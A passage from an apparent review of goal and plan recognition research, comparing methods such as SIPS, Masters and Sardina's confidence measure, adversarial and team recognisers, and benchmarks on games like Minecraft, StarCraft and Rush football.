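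The observer can't consider every partial plan the actor might have made, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a particle filter, as Massardi and colleagues did with plan libraries. In their filter, each particle is a simulated actor with a goal and a partial plan. The program, SIPS (Sequential Inverse Plan Search), extends a simulated actor's plan only when the observed actor reaches the end of it, so it doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal beforehand. It can also bring back a goal it has dropped, although the main tests didn't use this feature.

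The baseline assumed a noisily rational actor and calculated the value of each state for each goal. A second version of the baseline knew the test paths in advance and concentrated its calculations on them, which no real observer could do. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the true goal ranked first, after a quarter and then three-quarters of the path:

| Test | Goals | SIPS | Baseline | Baseline that knew the paths |
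|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi collecting a passenger | 3 | 53, 67 | 33, 92 | 42, 86 |
| Maze with keys and gems | 3 | 74, 74 | 33, 33 | 44, 80 |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 78, 91 | 42, 56 | 73, 96 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 65, 87 | 5, 5 | 94, 100 |

In the maze and the server test, the ordinary baseline did no better than guessing because its calculations had not converged. Those results show that SIPS needs less computation, but not that its model of the actor is better. It is fairer to compare SIPS with the baseline that knew the paths. SIPS did better than that baseline early on in three of the four tests, but worse in all four by the three-quarter point. SIPS took 0.86 seconds per step in the maze and 28 in the server test, compared with 154 and 1,069 for the ordinary baseline. The ordinary baseline was faster only in the taxi test, which had 125 states.

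SIPS also had an advantage in these tests because the inefficient paths came from the same model of the actor that it assumes. Its accuracy with the blocks fell to 43 per cent when the simulated actor used a much cruder estimate of the remaining cost. In a separate test with paths produced by five people, SIPS identified 79 per cent of their goals in the maze and 73 per cent with the blocks.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to judge the actor's goal on ten paths through the maze, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. The correlation with people's judgements was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the baseline that was given the paths in advance. On one path, the actor turned back to fetch a key it had passed. The baseline kept ranking the wrong gem as most likely, because it treats mistakes as random errors in single steps, which makes it fairly likely that an actor will undo what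 it has just done.

### Slips, bad plans and muddled goals

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of mistake to this model. The actor may do something it didn't plan, such as dropping a block, or may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. In the paper's spelling test, an actor who wants to spell "pear" stacks the letters as "paer" before correcting them. People recognised the word as soon as all four letters were in the stack, despite the wrong order.

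In the maze, the model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with the judgements of 18 people on 16 paths. When the actor wasted a key and locked itself out, people became confident about its goal as soon as it opened the first door. The noisily rational model instead raised the probability of a different gem, the only one the actor could still reach without a key. However, that simpler model matched people slightly better when the actor only took a few false steps. An observer therefore needs to allow for both kinds of error.

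The length of a detour helps to distinguish a slip from a failure to plan. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. Turning back after one step looks like a slip, while turning back at the bus stop looks like a failure to plan.

The player in the bridge example might also have failed to plan far enough ahead. The route over the bridge is shorter, so a player who looks only two steps ahead might walk north even after hearing about the closure. Suppose that half of port-bound players do this, and that 90 per cent of those turn east when they plan again at the bridge. The probability that the player is heading for the mine then ends at 0.38, as it did in the Bayesian network with a node for seeing the closed bridge. An observer can't tell from the path whether the player didn't know about the closure or didn't think about it, but the companion character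 should go to the port in either case.

### Lowering confidence when behaviour makes no sense

These models need assumptions about how actors go wrong. GRAIL learned its actors' habits from demonstrations, but an observer may have neither demonstrations nor a theory of the errors. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, consider how confident a recogniser should be in that situation. They prove that Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula can become more confident as the actor's behaviour makes less sense for every goal, when one would expect it to become less confident. This happens if the actor wastes the same amount of effort whatever its goal is.

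For example, suppose the cost differences for two goals are 0 and 2. With β at 1, the likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.119, so the first goal has a probability of 0.81. Now suppose the actor walks in a circle that adds four steps to the cost of reaching either goal. The differences become 4 and 6, and the likelihoods fall to 0.018 and 0.0025. The first goal's probability rises to 0.88, even though the circle gives the observer no information about the destination.

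Masters and Sardina measure how efficient the behaviour looks under the most favourable interpretation:

R = max over *G* of (cost of the best plan for *G*) / (cost of the best plan for *G* that fits the observations).

R is 1 if the actor is on a shortest path to at least one goal, and falls as the behaviour becomes wasteful for all of them. Their new formula makes the probability of a goal proportional to exp(−β Δ(G, O)), where Δ is the same cost difference as before and β = R^γ. The designer chooses γ, which determines how fast confidence drops. In their example, an actor sets off towards one of three goals and then keeps circling back to the same square. The table gives the probability of the leading goal, with γ at 2:

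| Visits to the square | 2010 formula, β fixed at 0.1 | Masters and Sardina's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The new formula never changes which goal ranks first, so a true goal that the old one ranked too low stays too low. It can only stop the observer from acting too confidently on the ranking. In the bridge example, it gives the port a probability of 0.71 after the first step east, compared with 0.88 for the 2010 formula with β at 1. But while the player is still walking north, R is 1 and the mine's probability is above 0.999. R falls only when the player turns round, by which time the companion may have left for the mine. Masters and Sardina also leave open how the observer should regain confidence once the actor behaves sensibly again.

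They suggest that a recogniser could treat very low confidence as a sign of possible deception. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) likewise warns that an actor that looks irrational may be rational and deceptive. Unlike a mistaken actor, a deceptive one chooses its apparent errors for their effect on the observer.

### When the actor responds to the observer

A keyhole observer uses the same likelihoods regardless of what the actor knows about the observer. An actor that learns those likelihoods can predict how the observer will interpret each action, and the observer will never detect that its evidence has become unreliable.

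One remedy is to include deception in the likelihood. Suppose the observer thinks that 30 per cent of port-bound players imitate mine-bound ones. The likelihood of the rope and the walk north for a port-bound player then rises from 0.1 to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.54 = 0.232, and the probability that the player is bound for the mine falls from 0.84 to 0.70. But the 30 per cent is a guess, and players might imitate more or less often depending on how the observer reacts.

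Lisý, Píbil and colleagues (2012), in *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition*, calculate both sides' behaviour together. At each step the actor chooses an action while the observer chooses a sensor setting, and neither sees the other's choice. The observer then receives a report of the action, which may be wrong. When a plan ends, the actor receives

g / (1 + n),

where *g* is the value of the plan and *n* is the number of its actions that the observer identified correctly. The observer tries to make this number as small as possible. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Both strategies usually involve some randomness, because an opponent can exploit a predictable choice. An interactive POMDP would instead stop at a fixed depth of reasoning about the other side.

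The equilibrium supplies the priors for the actor's plans. In the paper's example, three plans are worth 9, 9 and 7 to the actor, and their probabilities given the observations are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. An ordinary recogniser picks the third plan, as does one that multiplies each probability by the plan's value, which gives 1.8, 2.7 and 3.5. Lisý and colleagues argue that a rational actor would never choose a plan worth 7 when it could have one worth 9, so they exclude the third plan and pick the second. This is sound if the actor is rational and the values are right. If the actor has miscalculated and chosen the third plan, the observer has again excluded the correct answer by assuming too capable an actor.

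The test used a simulated computer network in which the attacker had more than 150,000 possible plans and the observer had three sensor settings. The program approximates the equilibrium by simulating many games and gradually favouring the choices that worked. It ranked the true plan first in 38.6 per cent of runs, and the plan's median rank was fifth. Measured by the payoff formula, the program also did better than a random setting or any fixed setting, and only slightly worse than an observer that knew the plan and chose the best setting for each action.

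The method was tested on five plans that the program itself rated as likely for a rational attacker, which favoured the method. Results were worst for the least likely of the five. The observer also had two minutes of computing time per step, too long for most games. Lisý and colleagues have no full proof that the program converges to an equilibrium, and they assume that each side knows the other's options and what every plan is worth.

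### What a wrong guess would cost

An observer may care more about avoiding the worst mistake than about finding the most likely goal. In *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka rank each explanation by its probability multiplied by the harm to the observer if it were true. They point out that hostile plans are rare, so a recogniser that ranks explanations by probability alone will nearly always rank a harmless one first. If it reports every improbable threat, it will raise many false alarms.

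In one example, a passenger in an airport bends down, and the observer can't see whether they are picking something up or leaving it behind. Picking something up has a probability of 0.6 and a loss of 0 for the observer. Leaving something behind has a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 10, so its expected loss is 4 and it ranks first. An earlier system for simulated air combat always assumed the worst explanation, however improbable. Multiplying each loss by its probability lets the observer ignore a serious but extremely unlikely threat.

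The same calculation could settle the near-tie in the simplest Bayesian network for the bridge example, where the mine had a probability of 0.52 and the port 0.48. Suppose a guard can defend only one place, and the loss would be 10 for the port and 2 for the mine. Leaving the port undefended has an expected loss of 4.8 and leaving the mine undefended about 1, so the guard should defend the port. The mine is still the more likely goal, and a program that reports the most damaging explanation as the most likely one would mislead its users.

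In another test, simulated drivers either kept to their lane or zigzagged between lanes, and each lane change added a penalty to the driver's total. With a suitable threshold for that total, the program caught all 100 dangerous drivers and wrongly flagged one safe driver in 100. The researchers chose the threshold from the same data, so this result is probably optimistic.

Some hostile plans aren't in any library because nobody has seen them before. For these, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka use SBR, the fast plan-library recogniser from the robot football work, with a library of normal behaviour only. If no stored plan fits, SBR reports an anomaly. The test used noisy copies of paths that people had walked in video recordings. With the right tolerance for small deviations, SBR found every abnormal path and raised no false alarms. It needed about 2.5 seconds to detect every U-turn. It raised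 false alarms on about 2.4 per cent of 164 normal paths from a commercial tracking system.

An anomaly only means that the library has no matching plan. With the bridge example's small plan library, a player who turned back at the closed bridge could trigger the same alarm as an intruder. The method also assumes that adversaries don't know they are being observed or don't care. It can detect a hostile actor that behaves naturally, but one that imitates normal behaviour would match a plan in the library.

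### What an observer would believe

People who watch other agents don't reason like the programs in the earlier sections. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) therefore models the goal that a human-like observer would believe the agent has, whether or not the belief is correct. This observer has a limited memory, notices only some of what happens and tends to stick to its first opinion.

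The model represents this last tendency, *confirmation bias*, by using each answer as the prior for the next and by adjusting β. When the actor's latest move fits the goal the observer already favours, β rises to 1 and the observer treats the move as strong evidence. Otherwise, β falls and the observer largely ignores the move. In one example, an actor zigzags between two goals and then arrives at a third. On arrival, the standard formula gives the third goal the highest probability, 0.49, but the biased observer still gives 0.96 to the first goal it settled on.

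When several things happen at once, the model's observer remembers only one, chosen by how noticeable it is and how well it fits what the observer already remembers. Memories also fade. An observer that has forgotten where the actor started will judge the path as if it began somewhere else, and may find a different goal more plausible.

The standard cost difference covers the whole observation sequence, so using the previous posterior as the new prior counts early evidence repeatedly. Masters and colleagues show that this change alone can leave an observer believing in the wrong goal after the actor has reached its real one. They regard this as a realistic human error, but it would be a bug in an ordinary recogniser.

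The examples all use small grids, and the paper doesn't fit the model to people's actual judgements. In a second paper with the same main title, Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021) use stage magic as evidence that such errors are predictable. A magician's audience expects a trick and could in principle see everything, yet nearly everyone reaches the same false conclusion, so suspicion and a clear view are not enough to protect a human observer. A program can at least avoid errors of attention and memory by storing every observation.

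### Why teams multiply the hypotheses

With one player and three possible goals, the observer has three hypotheses. Five players can divide into groups in 52 ways. If each group pursues one of the three goals, and different groups may share a goal, there are 1,866 combinations of groups and goals. If a plan has five distinct parts, there are also 120 ways to assign one player to each part.

Recognising each player's plan separately would avoid this growth but lose the connections between players. One player may buy a rope for another, so an observer can infer something about the team's goal from the purchase, but little about where the buyer is going. In a Dota gank, each player's walk may look pointless until the observer considers all the players together.

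Rieffer-Champlin (2023), in *Team Plan Recognition*, reviews seven methods that treat team members as individual agents. Four use plan libraries. In a 2010 method by Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle, the observations form a table with one column per agent and one row per time step, and the library contains smaller tables, each showing how a group carries out a task. The program looks for a set of library tables that covers every observed action exactly once. This set identifies both the groups and their tasks. But the method requires complete observations, and no library table can cover an action that belongs to no task.

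Later methods relax these requirements. Sukthankar and Sycara's 2011 library marks the points where a team has to split up. Their program uses the order of events and the size of each group to discard plans before the main search, and it tolerates noisy observations. Zhuo's 2019 method allows gaps in both the observations and the library, and searches for the explanation that satisfies the most constraints. It can handle more situations than the jigsaw method, but its answer may be wrong.

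The other three methods use planners. Argenta and Doyle's 2017 program uses a planner to find the lowest-cost plans that fit each possible assignment of agents to goals and the observations so far. It treats assignments with lower-cost plans as more likely. To save time, it re-evaluates only some assignments after each new action. Shvo and colleagues used planners that handle simultaneous actions and, in later work, planners that represent what each agent believes. Both of their systems ran out of time more often as the number of agents or possible actions grew.

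Argenta and Doyle's method was the only one of the seven that could give answers while the team was still acting. The others could help analyse a finished match, but a companion needs to know during the match which group to join. Rieffer-Champlin recommends more work on online methods and on using what team members say to each other. Such messages can greatly help recognition, and one system from 2002 inferred a team's progress from them alone.

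### Actors that want to be understood

Team members often want their teammates to recognise what they are doing, which makes their actions stronger evidence of their goals. Suppose a port-bound player in the bridge example walks north with probability 0.05 instead of 0.5, to avoid misleading the companion. After the rope and the walk north, the probability that the player's goal is the mine is 0.98, compared with 0.84 for a player who ignores the companion. An observer who wrongly assumes that the player wants to be understood will be overconfident.

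*Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* describes earlier experiments in which people often recognised the goals of very inefficient movements quickly and took longer over optimal ones. Research by Dragan and colleagues, which Masters and colleagues discuss, suggests that this is because a movement is easiest to read when it rules out other goals. An actor may take a longer path to do this. Masters and Sardina's measure would count the extra distance as a sign of irrationality, so the recogniser could lose confidence because the actor was trying to be clear.

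A cooperative actor can also answer questions. Fagundes, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2014), in *Dealing with Ambiguity in Plan Recognition under Time Constraints*, propose that an observer should interrupt only if no explanation has reached the required level of certainty and the observer expects the ambiguity to last until it is too late to respond usefully. The observer estimates how long the ambiguity will last from earlier occasions when it saw the same step in similar circumstances.

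If the companion must leave within three steps to reach the port in time, and players who turned back at the bridge have usually taken seven more steps to reveal their goal, it should ask at once. If it had ten steps to spare, it could wait and watch. Fagundes and colleagues warn that people may answer slowly or start ignoring a system that asks too often, and that in a hostile setting an adversary might intercept the messages.

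## What surveys and comparative tests show

Researchers usually test a new recogniser against one or two others, on data they chose themselves. Surveys cover far more methods, but they compare published claims without rerunning the programs, and the criteria for sorting the methods differ from survey to survey. Few tests run different kinds of recogniser on the same data, and few measure whether recognising a goal helps the observer play better.

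### How the surveys divide the field

Seif El-Nasr and colleagues, who objected that nobody could write a plan library for every gank (a surprise attack on another player), cover the methods in an Educative course for people who analyse game data. The course's closing summary lists probabilistic methods built on planning, Bayesian networks, hidden Markov models, Markov logic networks, MDPs and recurrent neural networks, but not plan libraries or POMDPs. Its main advice is to avoid recurrent networks where people need to understand the model's answer.

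These analysts usually have complete recordings and can take their time. Educative's *Introduction to Advanced Sequence Analysis* includes puzzles that are too hard and players who have strayed from the intended path among the things they look for. Sometimes a person does the recognising. *Unlocking Player Strategy* (Teng and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) presents INSPECT, a program that turns game logs into visual maps of how players tackled a problem, so that a developer can see where they got stuck. *And then they died* (2020), a paper on analysing competitive video games, says that recurrent networks learn from sequences of actions but leave out the context of the game, which is a reason to keep a person involved.

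Robertson and Watson (2014), in *A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI*, concentrate on StarCraft and divide plan recognisers by how they reason. *Deductive* recognisers compare the situation with what would be expected under each known plan. *Abductive* ones make whatever assumptions would explain the observations. *Probabilistic* ones use statistics, and *case-based* ones look up similar situations from earlier games. The groups overlap. For example, they call a 2010 recogniser by Kabanza and colleagues deductive, although it also calculates each plan's probability. Their probabilistic group contains both Synnaeve and Bessière's Bayesian network and the hidden Markov models of build orders, although the two kinds of model treat time quite differently.

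Surveys define the same labels differently. Mirsky and colleagues call recognition "intended" when the actor wants the observer to understand it. Robertson and Watson call it "intended" when somebody has marked the plans for the program to learn, so they apply the term to Kabanza and colleagues' recogniser even though its actor is a hostile opponent. Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021), in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, treat "behaviour recognition" as another name for activity recognition, while the 2024 survey discussed below lists the two as separate problems.

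Albrecht and Stone's 2018 survey is broader, covering plan recognition as one of several ways to model another agent, alongside classification, graphical models and recursive reasoning, which includes interactive POMDPs. Nashed and Zilberstein's 2022 survey is about opponents, so it doesn't cover companion characters. Meneguzzi and Pereira's 2021 survey covers only goal recognition as planning.

*A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues, 2024) covers recognisers that are not given a description of the environment. It classes eight methods as *model-agnostic*, meaning that the recogniser never builds such a description, and 14 as *model-approximate*, meaning that it first learns or completes a rough one. A hand-written plan library therefore counts as model-based, while the library that LEXlearn learns for ELEXIR counts as model-free, although ELEXIR uses both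 in the same way. The distinction between model-based and model-free methods is useful to a designer who has only recordings or only an expert to draw on, but much less useful for deciding what to assume about the actor.

Amado and colleagues do not name a best approach in their survey. Deep learning needs a lot of data, is hard to explain and often fails outside the situations it was trained on. Reinforcement learning needs a well-designed reward and extensive training in a simulator. Symbolic methods instead need an expert's time. Amado and colleagues also leave partial observability and multiple agents out of their categories because none of the model-free methods they cover dealt with them, though both are ordinary conditions in a team game with fog of war.

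Robertson and Watson knew of only one study of cooperation in real-time strategy games. In that study, people rated a computer-controlled ally as more fun to play with when it communicated its intentions. Robertson and Watson suggest adapting methods for modelling opponents to model allies.

They also found that almost every StarCraft paper they reviewed had its own way of evaluating results, and they considered many of the experiments poor. In work on build orders, for example, Synnaeve and Bessière counted wrong buildings, whereas the tests of the 2012 hidden Markov model measured predicted numbers of units, so the results don't show which model is better. An earlier project, TIELT, had tried to give researchers a shared testing environment, but few adopted it.

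### Different recognisers on the same data

Rabkina and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents*, compared three recognisers. The first was a version of ELEXIR that uses Monte Carlo tree search, a sampling method, to avoid examining every explanation. The second was PANDA-Rec, the 2018 recogniser based on an HTN planner. The third was their own system, RAGeR, which finds the stored task whose structure most resembles part of the observation sequence, replaces those actions with the task's name, and repeats this until it reaches a goal.

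The actor was a program playing Minecraft, a game about gathering resources and building things. It had up to seven goals, all of them kinds of food. The researchers varied how much of the actor's thinking reached the observer. The first set of data held 100 plans taken directly from the actor's planner. The second held 849 records of what the actor then did in the game. The third was a version of the second in which, for example, "moved to this chicken" became "moved to this area", since an outsider can't see which chicken the actor has in mind. They then damaged the second set by deleting actions at random or by swapping the objects involved. These are the F-scores, where 1 is perfect:

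| Data | PANDA-Rec | ELEXIR | RAGeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor's plans | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Actions as carried out | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| What an outsider could see | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| As carried out, 25% of actions deleted | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| As carried out, 75% of actions deleted | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| As carried out, 75% of objects swapped | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

PANDA-Rec's perfect score comes from data that suited it, because an HTN planner had also produced the plans. Its score fell when the observations came from an actor playing Minecraft. An actor standing close enough to the wheat it harvests picks it up automatically, so the record has no "gather" action. PANDA-Rec accepts a goal only if the observations exactly match the beginning of one of its plans, so a single skipped step breaks the match. ELEXIR does better because its rules cover shorter stretches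 of a plan, some of which still fit. Both programs reject an action when its object is of the wrong type, such as harvesting a chicken, which explains the last row.

RAGeR's resistance to missing actions looks almost too good. Rabkina and colleagues suggest that deletion mostly removed uninformative actions because these were more numerous, but they also mention that some sequences ended up empty. A plan for beef has about five actions, and if each has a 75 per cent chance of deletion, all five disappear 24 per cent of the time. No recogniser can work out a goal from an empty sequence, so the rise to 0.83 needs further explanation, perhaps in how the researchers scored these sequences.

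A second test used the Monroe problems, which cover ten disaster-relief goals. With undamaged data, ELEXIR scored 0.92, PANDA-Rec 0.88 and RAGeR 0.41. Deleting a quarter of the actions reduced ELEXIR's score to 0.23 and PANDA-Rec's to 0.27, while RAGeR's did not change. RAGeR always takes the closest match without considering alternatives, which seems to lower its score when many tasks look alike.

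The researchers recommend PANDA-Rec for plans generated by a planner, ELEXIR for ordinary records of behaviour, and RAGeR for unreliable data. This advice is reasonable for the two domains tested, but each program needed its knowledge in a different form, and one of the researchers wrote the Minecraft models for PANDA-Rec and ELEXIR by hand. The researchers acknowledge that one program may have been given better knowledge than another, or made better use of it.

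Amado and colleagues' survey summarises two other comparisons of planning and learning. Maynard and colleagues (2019) found that neural networks could predict goals quickly and match Ramírez and Geffner's method, but only in a few of the domains and with a very large training set. Borrajo and colleagues (2020) found that planning did better when the steps of a plan could come in several orders, and learning did better when particular actions went with particular goals. The rope in the bridge example fits the second case. A learned recogniser would pick up the link between ropes and mines from its recordings, while a planner would miss it unless the domain model included a use for the rope.

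No published test appears to compare a plan library, a Bayesian network, a hidden Markov model and a POMDP on the same game. Rabkina and colleagues considered POMDPs but left them out because they take so much computation. Anyone choosing among the four has to rely on what each one assumes and on tests with different data, goals and measures of success.

### Recognisers compared with people

A recogniser can also be useful for predicting what a person would infer, for instance when a game character has to seem human. Treger and Kaminka tested this in *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition*, using results from an experiment by Berkovitz and Parush. In that experiment, thirty people watched a robot arm move towards one of two objects and pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which. The arm followed 14 paths, seven to each object, ranging from a straight line to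 a wide curve.

For each object, people were quickest on the path that stayed furthest from the other object. This was the straight line for one object and the most roundabout path for the other. People were slowest on paths that at first overlapped with a path to the other object, even though they never saw two paths at once.

Treger and Kaminka simulated the 14 movements and ran four recognisers that assume efficient behaviour. For each path, they noted the point after which the recogniser's probability for the correct object stayed above one half. They measured how well these points predicted people's average response times using R², the share of the variation that a straight line through the data accounts for. Ramírez and Geffner's method, Masters and Sardina's, and a third by Vered and colleagues produced identical points, with an R² of 0.39. Dragan and colleagues' measure of how readable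 a movement is had an R² of 0.05. The 0.39 overstates how well the three methods match people, because it comes mostly from one of the two objects. For the other, the methods always settled on the correct object early, however long people took.

Treger and Kaminka think that people had built up a small plan library during the experiment. After a few curved paths, they expected more of them. Their own recogniser, LRGR, therefore compares the movement so far with stored paths. If the movement lies on a stored path *t*, that path scores 1. Otherwise its score is

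M(t) = C(start, g) / [C(o) + C(o, t) + C(t, g)],

where C(start, g) is the cost of the shortest route to goal *g* and C(o) is the cost of the movement so far. C(o, t) is the cost of getting from the current position to the nearest point on *t*, and C(t, g) is the cost of the shortest route from there to the goal. Each goal takes the score of its best path, and dividing by the total turns the scores into probabilities. When stored paths to both objects overlap, both goals score highly and the recogniser hesitates, as people did.

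With all 14 paths in its library, LRGR reached an R² of 0.69. Removing the path that the arm was following raised this to 0.80, so the result doesn't depend on the library containing that path. It is still based on 14 averages from a single experiment. People saw the paths in random order. If they were learning a library as they went, overlap should have slowed them less on the first few paths, but the averages can't show whether it did.

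These results are less favourable to inverse planning than Baker and colleagues' were, but the two experiments measured different things. Baker and colleagues asked people how likely they thought each goal was, while Berkovitz and Parush measured how soon people were willing to commit to one.

People also use clues that most recognisers are not given. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, studied how people infer goals in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Actions mattered most, but timing and whether a goal was solvable also influenced people's answers, especially when the actions were uninformative. A model that included these clues matched those answers more closely than existing algorithms did. In the bridge example, a long pause within sight of the bridge might well persuade a human teammate that the player had just discovered something, but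 none of the models computed on that example takes pauses as input.

### Planner bias in benchmarks

Most researchers in recognition by planning use the same collection of test problems, which Ramírez and Geffner started and Pereira and Meneguzzi extended. Planning programs produced the behaviour in it. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, argue that this biases the results. A goal often has several equally good plans, but these planners search in similar ways, and the collection doesn't test a recogniser on different plans for the same goal. If the two paths to the mine were equally long and the planner always chose the western one, the tests wouldn't show how a recogniser handles a player who prefers the eastern one.

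Abdelwahed and colleagues used a planner that returns several different plans, generated five for each goal, and deleted some of the actions at random. They then asked how many of the five versions a recogniser got right. In an example with blocks and half the actions visible, Pereira and colleagues' landmark recogniser found the goal in one version out of five. The table gives its precision over the whole collection, in per cent, when an answer counts as correct only if the recogniser succeeds on enough of the versions:

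| Actions observed | At least 1 of 5 right | At least 3 of 5 right | All 5 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 31 | 13 |
| 30% | 78 | 61 | 35 |
| 50% | 90 | 80 | 54 |
| 70% | 95 | 90 | 77 |
| 100% | 95 | 95 | 93 |

The paper's table starts at 81 per cent with a tenth of the actions, but that column has a pass mark of zero, so a recogniser that was wrong on all five versions would still pass. The fall from 81 to 13 therefore overstates the effect, and 57 is a better starting point.

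Even the smaller drop is hard to interpret, because getting five answers right is harder than getting one right, whoever made the plans. Averaging over the five possible pass marks gives a rough single-version precision of 34 per cent with a tenth of the actions and 76 per cent with half. In the language-model test, which used different problems, landmark counting had a precision of 39 per cent with a tenth of the actions, so the new data may not be much harder when each sequence is scored separately.

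Abdelwahed and colleagues compare accuracy on the new data with accuracy on the old collection, where the recogniser scored 85 per cent after seeing a tenth of the actions and 95 per cent after seeing half. On the new data, it falls below 85 per cent with a tenth of the actions only when it has to solve at least three of the five versions, and below 95 per cent with half only when it has to solve all five. This accuracy measure also counts every wrong goal that the recogniser rejects as a correct answer.

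The bottom row of the table is a problem for their argument, because when the recogniser sees every action, it makes almost no difference which of the five plans the actor follows. The drop in scores at low observation levels could come largely from which actions happened to be left after the deletion. To separate the two causes, the researchers would need to delete actions from a single plan in five different ways and see whether the scores fell as far. They also tested only one recogniser, so they can't show that the old collection favours some recognisers over others.

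The paper's suspicion is still reasonable, and other experiments support it. PANDA-Rec's score fell by more than a quarter when the data changed from an HTN planner's plans to the actions that followed, although skipped steps caused some of the drop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' SIPS also did much worse on the block problems when the simulated actor didn't plan in the way SIPS assumed. Both systems scored highest when the actor planned as the recogniser assumed.

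### Whether recognition improves play

Recognising a goal correctly doesn't help an observer if it happens too late, or if changing plans loses more than it gains. In *Improving Offensive Performance Through Opponent Modeling*, Laviers, Sukthankar and colleagues (2009) measured both recognition and the effect of acting on it in Rush 2008, an American football simulation. Each side chose one of eight plays from its starting formation, and the attackers could switch plays after recognising the defence's.

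The classifier trained on 40 simulated examples of each combination of play and formation. At the second time step it was right 12.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among eight plays. At the third it was right 97 per cent of the time, so the attackers could usually identify the opposing play almost at once. Further observations didn't improve its accuracy.

Using this knowledge to improve the play was harder. Changing to the play with the best record against the recognised defence generally produced poor results, because the players were already running somewhere else and had to retrace their steps. It worked better to list the plays that gained more than 1.95 yards on average against that defence and choose the one most similar to the play in progress. This raised the average gain by 29 per cent, from 2.82 yards to 3.65. Changing the instructions of only the quarterback and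 the two running backs worked better still.

The defence in these tests never bluffed or invented a play. Recognition was close to perfect, so the experiment mainly tests how to respond to a known plan. A human team might not be recognisable by the third step. *A Real-Time Opponent Modeling System for Rush Football*, a later paper by Laviers and Sukthankar, starts from the problem that players often have to commit themselves before they can infer what the opponent intends. Their program learns during play how to repair a plan already under way.

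Perfect knowledge of how an opponent will behave sometimes adds little. Robertson and Watson describe a program by Churchill and colleagues that searched for good moves in small simulated StarCraft battles and won 92 per cent of them on average against scripted opponents. When the researchers gave it the opponents' scripts, it won at least 95 per cent against each. The gain was small because the search already won most battles without the scripts.

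Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, studied when inferring an opponent's goal is worth the effort. Two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid, and each sees only as far as two squares (thick fog) or five (thin fog). The learner is a neural network that estimates the future reward of each move. In one version it also receives a map of where the opponent is probably heading, which a second network produces from what the learner has seen so far. Petran and Edelkamp trained this second network by labelling each moment in hindsight with the food the opponent reached next, much as Ha and colleagues labelled players' actions in Crystal Island.

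One test used a sparse map with seven pieces of food, so an even share is 3.5. The researchers trained both versions against an opponent that goes for the nearest food. They then also tried a *forager* that picks its food at random and a *tracker*, which sees everything and tries to reach the food nearest the learner first. The table gives the extra food that the version with goal inference collected per game. In the last column, the researchers blanked out its map of the opponent's goal after training:

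| Opponent | Fog | Advantage | With the goal map blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Same as in training | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random forager | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random forager | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Goal inference helped against opponents whose goal was something in the environment. It hardly helped against the tracker, whose goal depends on the learner's position, because the learner already has that information. On a second map, food was packed so closely together that losing one piece mattered little, and goal inference made little difference there as long as the ordinary version had learned to play properly.

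These figures come from a training method that looks three steps ahead when it updates its estimates. With a method that looked only one step ahead, the ordinary version often failed to learn. On the sparse map in thin fog, all three of its training runs ended below half of an even share. The version with goal inference never failed this way. On the dense map in thick fog, it collected 0.57 more food than the ordinary version, and still collected 0.53 more when its goal map was blanked. Most of the benefit there therefore came during training, and the finished player barely used its inferences about the opponent.

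Each setting had only three training runs, and the advantage of 0.31 over the random forager has a standard deviation just as large. Blanking the map also gives the network a kind of input that was absent from training, so the last column reflects both the lost information and the effect of unfamiliar input. More seriously, the advantage may not come from goal inference at all, because the goal map summarises up to 50 earlier observations that the ordinary version could not access. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of goal inference from that of the extra history.

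Another of their results suggests that memory matters a good deal. They gave both versions a record of where the food and the opponent probably were, updated at each sighting. The advantage of goal inference on the sparse map, averaged over the two training methods, then fell from 0.96 to 0.04 in thin fog, partly because the version with goal inference got worse. In thick fog it fell only from 0.90 to 0.60. A player that can see most of the board may need little more than a record of where things were, while one that rarely sees its opponent still gains from inferring where it is going.
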